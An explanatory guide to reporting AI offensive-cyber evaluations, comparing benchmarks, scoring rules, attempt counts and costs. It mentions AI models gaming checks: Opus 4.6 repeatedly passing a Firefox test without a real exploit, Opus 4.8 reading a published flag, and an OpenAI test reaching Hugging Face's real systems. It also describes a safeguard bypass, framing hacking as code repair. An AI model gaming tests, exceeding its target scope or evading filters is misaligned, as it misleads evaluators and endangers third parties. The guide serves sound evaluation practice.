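# How to report offensive AI capability results without aiding attackers or misleading readers

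## What a report on AI hacking ability contains, and who uses it

A report on offensive AI capability describes how well an AI model can find flaws in software and use them to break into computers. AI companies publish such reports when they release a model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute publish their own tests, and university groups publish benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. The subject drew wide attention in April 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

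A report on AI hacking ability can fail by helping attackers or by misleading readers about what a model can do.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain a forbidden ability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes a good deal of work.

Someone first has to find the flaw, by reading the code or by feeding the program odd inputs until it misbehaves. They then have to trigger it on purpose, with an input that reaches the faulty code and usually crashes the program. Security researchers call this input a proof of concept because it shows that the flaw is real and reachable. A crash alone lets an attacker do little more than interrupt a service. To do more, the attacker must turn the crash into limited control, meaning a reliable way to read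 or change parts of the program's memory. With enough of this control, the attacker can run any code they choose on the target, which is called arbitrary code execution.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far along this path models get. It used 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and divided the work after discovery into 16 checkpoints. In May 2026, the eight publicly available models tested routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran its own code, on a single flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not among the eight, did so on 18 of the 41. In September, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the benchmark.

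To rob or cripple an organisation, attackers need to do more than run code on one machine. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), they survey a target, find a way in, and keep their access until they have stolen data or destroyed systems. Once inside, they typically have to move between machines and collect passwords. Testers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network, to measure how well AI systems can do this. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet carry out long attack sequences reliably. By that spring Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 UK AI Security Institute test runs (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*). In December OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range the institute had built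 (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

### Zero-days and N-days

Reports also differ in whether the flaws were already public. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about or have not yet fixed. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability with a fix that some systems have not yet installed. N is the number of days since the flaw became public.

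The choice between N-days and zero-days affects what a test can show. Descriptions of N-days, and sometimes finished exploits for them, are on the internet, so a model's training data may contain the answer. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) avoided most of this problem by scanning a working product with undisclosed flaws, though they acknowledge that the models' training data may have included its source code. Zero-days are a better test of whether a model can discover flaws, but testers cannot safely describe them until a fix exists. N-days are easier to write about but can still cause harm, because a fix shows attackers where the flaw was and some systems will not have installed it yet. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to such systems.

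The word "zero-day" also has a narrower sense. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attacks, counts a vulnerability as a zero-day only if attackers used it before a public fix appeared. It found 90 of these in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). When an AI company announces hundreds of zero-days, it usually means flaws that its model found and that no attacker is known to have used. Comparing the two numbers would wrongly suggest that the model is several times more dangerous than all the world's hackers combined.

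### Model, scaffold and safeguards

A headline such as "model X can write exploits" conflates the model, its scaffold and its safeguards. The model is the trained AI. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions and repeated attempts. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access limits that restrict what users can get from the model after its release.

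In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Both are the same underlying model, but when filters on Fable 5 detect a request about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In tests of exploit development, Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 about level with it. The Mythos 5 score indicates what an attacker could do after stealing the model or defeating Fable 5's filters, while the Fable 5 score indicates what an ordinary customer gets.

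*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap. With safeguards off, GPT-5.5 produced working exploits for 120 of 898 tasks. With OpenAI's default filters on, it made no progress towards an exploit in any of them. The second test used only ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show what a user trying to evade the filters might achieve.

Scaffolds can matter just as much. Riegler and colleagues gave a very small model a scaffold with hand-written rules for spotting suspicious code and a stock of ready-made attacks, and it found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the hand-made parts, the same model could not trigger any of them. This is an extreme case, and stronger models seem to depend less on their scaffolds. When Galea Curmi and Wilde added better instructions and a map of the code, a small model's severity-weighted yield of security findings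 rose by 86%, while that of GPT-5.5 rose by 2%, which is within the noise. A scaffold can also reduce performance. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), one built for a different model lowered the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 percentage points. A reader who learns only the model's name cannot tell whether the model or the scaffold was responsible for the score. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers who publish a scaffold name the exact model versions and test it with at least two models.

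### The parts of a report

ExploitGym is a useful example because it contains nearly everything a reader might look for. Its academic authors designed the test, and colleagues at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped with model access and some of the runs.

| Part | In ExploitGym | What it lets a reader infer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Turn a known flaw into an exploit, given a description and an input that triggers it | Which skill the test measured (here exploitation, since someone else had found the flaw) |
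| Success rule | Read a secret that only unauthorised code execution can reach, by way of the intended flaw | What the model had achieved when it "succeeded" |
| Attempts and budget | One attempt of up to two hours per task; about $35 per task for GPT-5.5 | How reliable and how costly success was, and whether more effort might raise it |
| Comparison | Seven models, with between 4 and 157 successes | Whether the result is unusual |
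| Evidence | Two authors checked 59 successful runs by hand against the verdicts of automated judges | How far to trust the count |
| Released material | Among other things, a summary of one successful run against V8 | Whether outsiders can check the work, and what attackers gain from it |
| Interpretation | Main results come with common software defences switched off; no Windows, iOS or Android targets | How far the result carries beyond the test |

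Each figure means little without the others. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, or about 17%. The tasks began from flaws that people already knew about, and the main test ran without defences that real systems normally have, so a newspaper would be wrong to report that "AI can hack one program in six". When the testers switched those defences on and repeated the 157 successful tasks, 45 exploits still worked. The test may also understate what a determined attacker could do, because it allowed only one two-hour attempt per task and an attacker would try again.

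Scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the field, points out that benchmarks differ in their tasks, scaffolds and rules for success, and that even together they give no estimate of real-world risk. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for writing up AI tests, asks authors who compare models to explain how uncertainty about the set-up could change the ranking. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says that if a test is to guide decisions about risk, its design, scoring and difficulty should be clear and ideally open to outside inspection. Outside inspection is harder to allow for a test of hacking ability than for a test of, say, arithmetic.

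### Who reads these reports

Software maintainers need to know the exact flaw and how to reproduce it, in private and before anyone else does. They care more about how many of the model's reports are false alarms than about how clever the model was, since an expert has to check each report. For this reason, Galea Curmi and Wilde sent maintainers only findings that a working proof of concept had confirmed.

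Defenders run the software in hospitals, banks and offices, but most cannot repair it themselves. They want to know which protections still hold and how quickly they must install fixes. They can act on this information without seeing any exploits. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports in one sentence that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened ones.

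Rival researchers ask for the most detail, because they need the model version, prompts, scaffold and scoring code to repeat a test or find a mistake in it. Lee and Brumley published all of their code and test environments, along with full transcripts of the runs by publicly available models. Other people can build on such material too, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* warns that academic tools become components in other actors' systems.

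Policymakers and the public need to know what has changed, compared with what, and how sure the testers are. They don't need the exploit itself. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a way around the safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards. The decision should have depended on how much the bypass added to what was already available, but there was no agreed way to state this.

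More official decisions of this sort are likely. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that by August the White House had finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Companies also use test results to classify their own models. OpenAI places a model in its "Critical" category if, among other things, it can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, so the classification depends heavily on how a tester defines "hardened". Outside analysts use the results to make forecasts. After an OpenAI hacking test reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Barry (2026) argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmarks had already pointed to models capable of such an attack.

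Attackers read these reports too. They gain most from the location of an unfixed flaw, a finished exploit, or a ready-to-run scaffold. They are already interested in AI, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first attacker the company had identified using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop.

### Two ways to fail

The risk of aiding attackers is what philosophers call an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. A report can also mislead readers by making a model seem more or less capable than it is. Bengio and colleagues note that a test overstates ability if the model saw the answers in training, and understates it if the testers failed to draw out what the model could do. Overstated results can lead to restrictions that hamper defenders, while understated results give defenders a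 reason to delay repairs.

Withholding details to avoid helping attackers can mislead readers. Suppose a laboratory's model finds an unfixed flaw in a program for converting old image files, and in 3 of 400 attempts writes an exploit that runs code. The program has few users and none of the usual protections. The laboratory worries that attackers will look for the flaw, so it publishes only one sentence, saying that its model exploited an unknown flaw in real-world software without human help. The sentence is true, but most readers will think of a web browser or a phone.

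Naming the program would correct readers' impression of the result, but until a fix exists, it would also show attackers where to look. The laboratory could have avoided much of the misunderstanding by describing the program in general terms, as a little-used tool without modern protections. Omitting the success rate protected nobody, because an attacker who knew that the model succeeded in 3 of 400 attempts still wouldn't know which program to examine or where its flaw was. At most, the attacker could better estimate what a similar search would cost. Readers would have learned from the same figure that the model usually failed.

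## What counts as a successful exploit

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores models by the crashes they cause, and several AI companies have since used it to report on their models. It contains 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects, drawn from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software by feeding programs huge numbers of odd inputs (fuzzing). For each flaw, the model gets a short description and the source code from before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw.

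To score an attempt, the testers run the model's input on the versions of the program from just before and just after the fix. The input must crash only the old version, which shows that it triggered the intended flaw. The crash is partly artificial because the testers build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks around memory operations and deliberately stops the program when a check fails. The software people use has no sanitizer, so the same input might have no visible effect there.

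A computer can apply this rule to thousands of attempts and get the same result every time. But the rule can be too strict. An attempt counts as a failure if its input also crashes the repaired version, even though the model may have triggered a previously unknown flaw. The CyberGym team found ten such flaws by examining inputs of this kind.

### Why a crash is not an exploit

Many flaws that crash a program never give an attacker control of it. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The flaw causes a crash, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit because it lets an attacker change only a few bytes of memory.

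A crash that looks minor can also come from a serious flaw. One task in ExploitGym came with an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal version. GPT-5.4 still developed it into an exploit that ran code, although the exploit stopped working when Wang and colleagues switched V8's defences back on. A count of crashes would have included the FFmpeg flaw but missed this one if it used the normal version of V8.

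The same model can score very differently under the two rules. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reproduced 67% of CyberGym's flaws. In ExploitGym, where success requires running code, Opus 4.6 exploited 12 of 520 flaws (2.3%) in ordinary programs. Those flaws came mainly from CyberGym's collection, and the testers supplied an input that triggered each one.

CyberGym has also become too easy. The best score in the original paper was 22%, Mythos Preview reached 83% in April 2026, and by September Anthropic had dropped the benchmark as saturated, meaning that leading models scored too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.5 had been close to solving all of CyberGym in late 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its successor's score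 of 67%. That score allowed only one attempt per task, so the two claims might be consistent if the earlier one allowed several.

Some researchers blur the difference between a crash and an exploit in their choice of verb. For example, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a related benchmark with 920 tasks, describes the model's job as writing proof-of-concept inputs "to exploit those vulnerabilities". "Trigger" would be more accurate and would not lead readers to expect working attacks.

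### The steps between a crash and control

For each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws in V8, Lee and Brumley gave the model the flawed version, a short description and the published fix, so it could locate the flaw by reading the fix. They grouped the 16 checkpoints, which are capabilities the model has to demonstrate, into five tiers, with Tier 5 the lowest. The crucial step is from Tier 3 to Tier 2, which requires getting past V8's sandbox, a barrier that confines a web page's JavaScript to its own part of memory. Unlike the main ExploitGym test, ExploitBench leaves the sandbox and V8's other standard defences on.

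For four of the nine models, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each level at least once in three attempts.

| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5: ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Tier 4: triggered the flaw, for instance by causing a crash | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Tier 3: gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
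| Tier 2: learned about or controlled memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 1: redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 1: ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 18 flaws to none at the top tier, but a test that stopped at Tier 4 would have shown a moderate lead of 37 to 27.

These figures come from the main setting, in which every model used the same plain scaffold. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on only one flaw, in a separate test with OpenAI's command-line tool.

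Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for Mythos Preview, with code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. This figure combines the main setting with a second one, in which the scaffold nudges a model to continue if it stops early and to wrap up when its budget runs low. Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws in the main setting and 16 with nudges. If both papers used the same attempts, it exploited 13 flaws in both settings, five only in the main one and three only with nudges, for a total of 21. The model had three chances at each flaw for the figure of 18 and six for the figure of 21. Lee and Brumley also report a figure of 21, but theirs is the number of flaws on which Mythos Preview reached Tier 2.

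For its newer Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counted runs instead of flaws, and 222 of 410 runs ended in code execution. It also reported an average of 11.8 out of 16 capabilities per run in the main setting. In that average, reaching the faulty line of code counts as much as taking over the program. Readers can't tell from a percentage alone, such as the 100% that OpenAI later reported for GPT-6 Astra, whether it measures flaws, runs or capabilities.

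The two papers also disagree about who did the testing. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for using its models and was not involved in the measurements. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Having outsiders verify results is useful, but it's weaker evidence than having them run the tests.

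Even the top tier falls short of a complete attack. Cheng and colleagues compare reaching it to taking control of one browser tab. Lee and Brumley did not test whether an exploit would work on other versions of V8 or whether the model could turn it into something an attacker could deploy. They warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks.

### By the intended flaw or by any route

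ExploitGym has 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. To succeed, a model has to use its assigned flaw to capture a flag, a secret that only unauthorised code can read. Wang and colleagues also counted flags captured by any route.

| Model | Flags captured by any route | Successes by the intended flaw | Successes that survived with defences on |
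|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 8% in flags and by 31% in successes, and has more than twice as many exploits that survive the defences. But GPT-5.5 leads in the kernel, where it exploited 22 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12. With defences on, GPT-5.5 exploited eight and Mythos Preview three.

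An attacker will use any flaw that works, so the flag count better measures what a model could do to these particular targets. A maintainer who wants to know how dangerous one flaw is needs the stricter count. Wang and colleagues chose the stricter count for their headline partly because old software often contains easier flaws, some of which a model may already know about. That count excludes another 69 flags that Mythos Preview captured. When the researchers read transcripts of such runs, they usually found that the model had noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one. Less often, it had judged the assigned flaw unusable and searched the program for another.

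The highest possible score is also unclear, because nobody has shown that all 898 flaws can be exploited, and some probably can't be. All the models together, including some runs with extra time, exploited 239. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the flaws but 66% of those that any model is known to have exploited. Its success rate on exploitable flaws therefore lies between these two figures.

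Both benchmarks include V8, so their results can be compared for the same model and software. With the sandbox on, Mythos Preview ran code on 44% of ExploitBench's V8 flaws but only 9% of ExploitGym's. This difference is weak evidence about the model because the test conditions differed. ExploitBench supplied the fix and allowed three attempts, while ExploitGym withheld the fix, allowed one attempt with defences off, and retested only the successes. ExploitGym also includes many flaws found by fuzzers, and these tend to be less serious than flaws reported by people.

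### Automatic checks and AI judges

ExploitBench uses only automatic checks. To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the checking program places a random number there that the exploit has to return. To prove code execution, the exploit has to attach a random label to the running program, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. The checking program repeats each test three times with new random values and a different memory layout, and the exploit earns credit only if it passes every time.

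Lee and Brumley later found 429 submissions in the main setting that contained fixed memory addresses, which the models had guessed or copied from an earlier run. None earned credit. The drawback is that exploits that work only some of the time also earn nothing, although an attacker who can try repeatedly might still find them useful.

Automatic checks can have loopholes. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a flaw in Firefox to read a secret file and copy its contents. The researchers strengthened the checking program several times because the model kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit.

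An automatic check may also fail to show how the model succeeded. ExploitGym's check shows that a model captured the flag, but deciding whether it used the intended flaw means reading a long record of its work. Wang and colleagues gave this job to two AI judges, one based on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6. On 58 runs that the researchers had also judged, the GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them every time and the Claude judge 56 times. In both of its errors, the Claude judge gave credit for exploiting an unrelated flaw.

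For most models, both judges scored every success and people settled the disagreements. For Anthropic's runs, including those of Mythos Preview, Claude was the only judge. It had wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, which would not change the headline result much, though the sample is too small for a firm estimate. Anthropic's later practice is harder to defend because each model judged its own exploits in the September results on a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks. A model that misunderstands a flaw while exploiting it could easily repeat the mistake as a judge.

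Lee and Brumley object to AI judges in general because their verdicts can vary and may depend on which model does the judging. Their own check for code execution tests what an exploit can do. This verifies that a model succeeded, but judging how it succeeded is a separate problem, and it is less clear how the check would treat an exploit that started from a different flaw in the same old version of V8.

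Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, show how much this can matter. They studied capture-the-flag puzzles, exercises in which a player proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. Six models made 1,435 attempts at 240 puzzles from four benchmarks and recovered 1,056 flags. The researchers then traced how the model had obtained each one:

- In 72.9% of cases, the model had carried out an attack.
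- In 10.9%, it had worked out the flag by reasoning, which human reviewers confirmed.
- In 16.2%, the record showed neither an attack nor a valid derivation.

In 151 cases in the last group, the model came across the flag in the open, and in only 17 did it remember the answer or look it up. In one of those 17, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target but scored a point by finding the organisers' published solution online and reading the flag there.

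Counting only flags backed by an attack lowered the models' scores by 17 to 23 percentage points and changed their ranking. That rule is too strict for some puzzles, because it also rejects answers that a model worked out legitimately. Milner and colleagues used AI judges from two companies to decide whether a run contained a real attack. Security researchers rechecked 92 of the runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that credited a real attack and 86.7% of those that found none. Simpler methods, such as searching the commands for keywords, could barely distinguish runs with a real attack from runs without one.

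Using both methods is probably best, with an automatic check for what the exploit achieved and a judge, tested against human experts, for how the model achieved it.

### Out of how many

For Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test, Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points, places where outside data enters a program, in about a thousand open-source projects. They didn't tell the models where to look for flaws. They graded the most severe crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash at tier 1 to full control over what the program does next at tier 5. ExploitBench numbers its tiers in the opposite order, so its tier 5 is the weakest result.

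Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers (8.5% of runs) and reached the top tier, full control, on ten targets (0.14%). Even the 0.14% rate is a concern, because the programs were fully up to date and an attacker may need only one success. Opus 4.6 had reached tier 3 once and never gone higher.

By September, Anthropic had cut the test to about 830 entry points where inputs that cause crashes were already known to exist, though the models were not given those inputs. Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all found some flaw in 79% to 80% of trials, so they were about equal when judged by crashes. But Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade 17 times, Mythos 5 did so 13 times and Opus 5 only four. The 79% can't be compared with the earlier 8.5% to show progress, because Anthropic had changed the set of targets.

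The most quoted comparison concerns Firefox. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. They did not say how many attempts Mythos Preview made. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, which describes its testing and safety, that Mythos Preview made 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. It succeeded in 72.4% of them, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6 in the same test.

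This test measured only exploitation, because the model started with crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. It could choose which crashes to develop into exploits, and almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. In total, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one. "181 exploits" and "four flaws exploited" are both correct, but a reader who saw only the first might think the model had exploited 181 separate flaws in Firefox.

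The researchers also tested against a stand-in for the part of Firefox that runs a web page, not a complete browser. It lacked the process sandbox that normally keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer, as well as the browser's other layers of defence. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues had made this limitation prominent, calling the two exploits by Opus 4.6 "crude" and explaining that Firefox's defences would have stopped them. In April, Carlini and colleagues moved the caveat to a footnote. The test doesn't show that Mythos Preview would fail against a complete browser, and their post says that it built an exploit for another, unnamed browser that escaped both of that browser's sandboxes. The 181 successes against the Firefox stand-in don't add to that separate evidence.

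Others can easily drop such details when they repeat a result. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 scored 88.4% on the Firefox test. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, an article on a training company's website, said that Fable 5 could "find and weaponize software vulnerabilities in 88.4% of attempts". The model had not found the vulnerabilities, its exploits had not been tested against a real browser's defences, and the score was for Mythos 5, the version without Fable 5's filters. People would be less likely to misreport the result if it were written as "given known crashes in a version of Firefox's JavaScript engine without its sandbox, the model ran code in 88% of attempts".

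Partial credit can also change how models compare. If the testers had counted attempts that gained at least partial control, Mythos 5 would have scored 90.0% and Opus 5 87.2%. When only complete exploits count, Opus 5's score is 52.4%.

### Success in dollars

Some researchers measure success in money, which is easier for non-experts to grasp. SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with partners, tests attacks on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after 1 January 2026. They chose that date so that none of the models could have seen the attacks in training. Each model had eight attempts per contract to find a flaw in a simulated copy and steal from it. The researchers took the largest amount the model stole from each contract, converted it into dollars at the exchange rate on the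 day of the real attack, and added up the amounts.

Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-highest model. Two models may exploit the same flaw but extract very different amounts, a difference that a count of exploits misses. Measuring the money taken also tests the whole task, since the model has to find the flaw itself.

But a real thief could earn less than the simulated revenue. The thief might have to sell a large amount of a little-traded currency, which would push down its price. The money might also be frozen before the thief could move it, or rivals might take it first. Simulated revenue also depends heavily on how much money each contract held. Suppose a test has one contract holding $20 million and eleven holding $100,000 each. A model that empties only the large one scores $20 million, while a model that empties all the others scores $1.1 million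 despite succeeding eleven times as often.

Something similar happened in the real test. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of Mythos Preview's lead to its being the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit the truebit contract, and only Mythos Preview exploited the makina contract. A difference of one or two contracts thus accounts for much of a $15 million gap. Reporting the number of contracts exploited and the amount taken from each would show this.

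The choice of measure also affects the trend. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the revenue Anthropic's models earn from exploits has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. Total revenue can jump when a model first exploits a single rich contract. The doubling cannot continue for long on the same test, because Mythos Preview has already exploited every contract and later models can improve only by taking more from each.

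*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of price, the bug bounties that organisations pay to people who report flaws. It draws on 40 bounties from 25 systems and has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and repairing a flaw, so it can put a value on defensive work as well as attacks. Its targets are web applications, where Lee and Brumley consider exploitation essentially a single step, so a pass or fail result loses less information than it does for a browser.

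A bounty reflects what an organisation will pay for a report, which may be far from what an attack would cost its victims. It also need not reflect how difficult the exploit is. Google offers the same $10,000 for a working exploit of any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. It pays only the first person to submit one that works on the version of V8 in use at the time, so multiplying Mythos Preview's 18 exploits by $10,000 would not show what it could have earned.

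### One run under each rule

Suppose testers give a model an old version of a JavaScript engine with its sandbox switched off, and a description of one known flaw. The model writes an input that crashes the engine through that flaw, but gets no further with it. It then finds a different flaw and uses it to run its own code and read a secret file. The exploit works about one time in three, and never with the sandbox on. The table applies each rule to this run, ignoring other differences between the tests.

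| Rule | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Success | The input crashed the old version through the known flaw, and the fix prevents the crash |
| ExploitBench | Tier 4, the second-lowest | The crash counts, but the exploit is unreliable and fails with the sandbox on |
| ExploitGym, any route | Flag captured | The model read the secret by running code |
| ExploitGym, intended flaw | Failure | The exploit used a different flaw |
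| ExploitGym, defences on | Failure | The exploit needs the sandbox to be off |
| Milner and colleagues' evidence check | Supported by an attack | The record shows an attack before the secret appeared |
| Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz ladder | Tier 5, the highest | Control of the program counts, whichever flaw the model used |
| Anthropic's Firefox test | Full exploit | The model ran code and read the secret, and the test has no sandbox |
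| SCONE-bench | $0 | The engine holds no money |
| A bounty for exploiting the known flaw | $0 | The model only crashed the engine with that flaw |

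## Attempts, budgets and comparisons between models

Once testers have chosen a rule for success, a model's score still depends on how many attempts they allow. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

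The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. For example, if a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails 16 times in a row is 0.95^16, or about 44%, so its pass@16 is about 56%. A company could truthfully report either 5% or 56% for this model.

Benchmarks use different values of k. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, lists pass@1 for ExploitGym, pass@8 for SCONE-bench and pass@16 for OpenAI's private cyber ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated company networks, uses pass@3. In its capture-the-flag test, OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each puzzle and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). If this means the best 12 of the 16, the score is equivalent to pass@16, because if any attempt succeeds, the best 12 will include a success. For a model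 with a 5% chance of success per attempt, pass@12 would be 46% and pass@16 would be 56%.

The most useful value of k in pass@k depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. A large k is appropriate for developing an exploit on the attacker's own computer, where hundreds of attempts can fail without anyone noticing. Pass@1 is a better guide for attacks inside a monitored company network, where the first mistake may set off an alarm.

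The formula works for a single task but not for a benchmark average. Suppose a model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others. Its average pass@1 and pass@16 are both 5%, because extra attempts don't help. The ExploitBench results came fairly close to this pattern. Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts per flaw, and on the 18 flaws where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it typically did so in two of the three. If it succeeded in exactly two-thirds of attempts on those flaws and never on the other 23, its average success rate was 29%. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in three attempts on 26 or 27 flaws, well above the actual 18. Readers can convert between pass@1 and pass@k only if testers publish the results for each task.

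### What a success costs

A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost per success is c/p. At $10 per attempt and a 5% chance of success, that is $200. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt and succeeded in 120 of 898, so each success cost about $260 on average.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash machines over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. That total is the more relevant figure, because an attacker looking for a flaw this serious would have had to pay for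 the whole search.

The search also produced several dozen other findings, so a typical flaw cost much less than $20,000 to find. If there were 40 findings in all, the average cost was at most $500. That figure excludes what Anthropic paid security contractors to validate reports by hand before it sent them to maintainers.

Even $20,000 is an uncertain estimate of the cost of finding a flaw this severe, because it rests on one success. If the runs had been alike, one success in a thousand would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The runs differed, though, because Anthropic pointed each one at a different file to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. A second run on the right file might well find the flaw again, but an attacker wouldn't know which file that was.

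The costs per attempt in ExploitBench can mislead in a similar way. GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw using OpenAI's own command-line tool, in a run that cost $17.80. But Lee and Brumley made 123 attempts with that tool at an average of $10 each, so the one exploited flaw cost about $1,230. Mythos Preview cost $204 per attempt in the main setting, about 20 times as much, but it exploited 18 flaws in 123 attempts, or about $1,400 per flaw. The two models therefore cost about the same per exploited flaw, although the GPT-5.5 figure depends on a single success.

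Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were much cheaper than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). This comparison leaves out failed runs, which an attacker would also pay for. Astra failed less often, so including the failed runs would probably have widened its cost advantage.

### Limits on turns, time and money

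Testers also have to decide when to stop an attempt. ExploitBench allows 300 turns, each a round of thinking followed by a tool call. ExploitGym allows two hours. According to Lee and Brumley, CyberGym allowed about 100 steps and $2.

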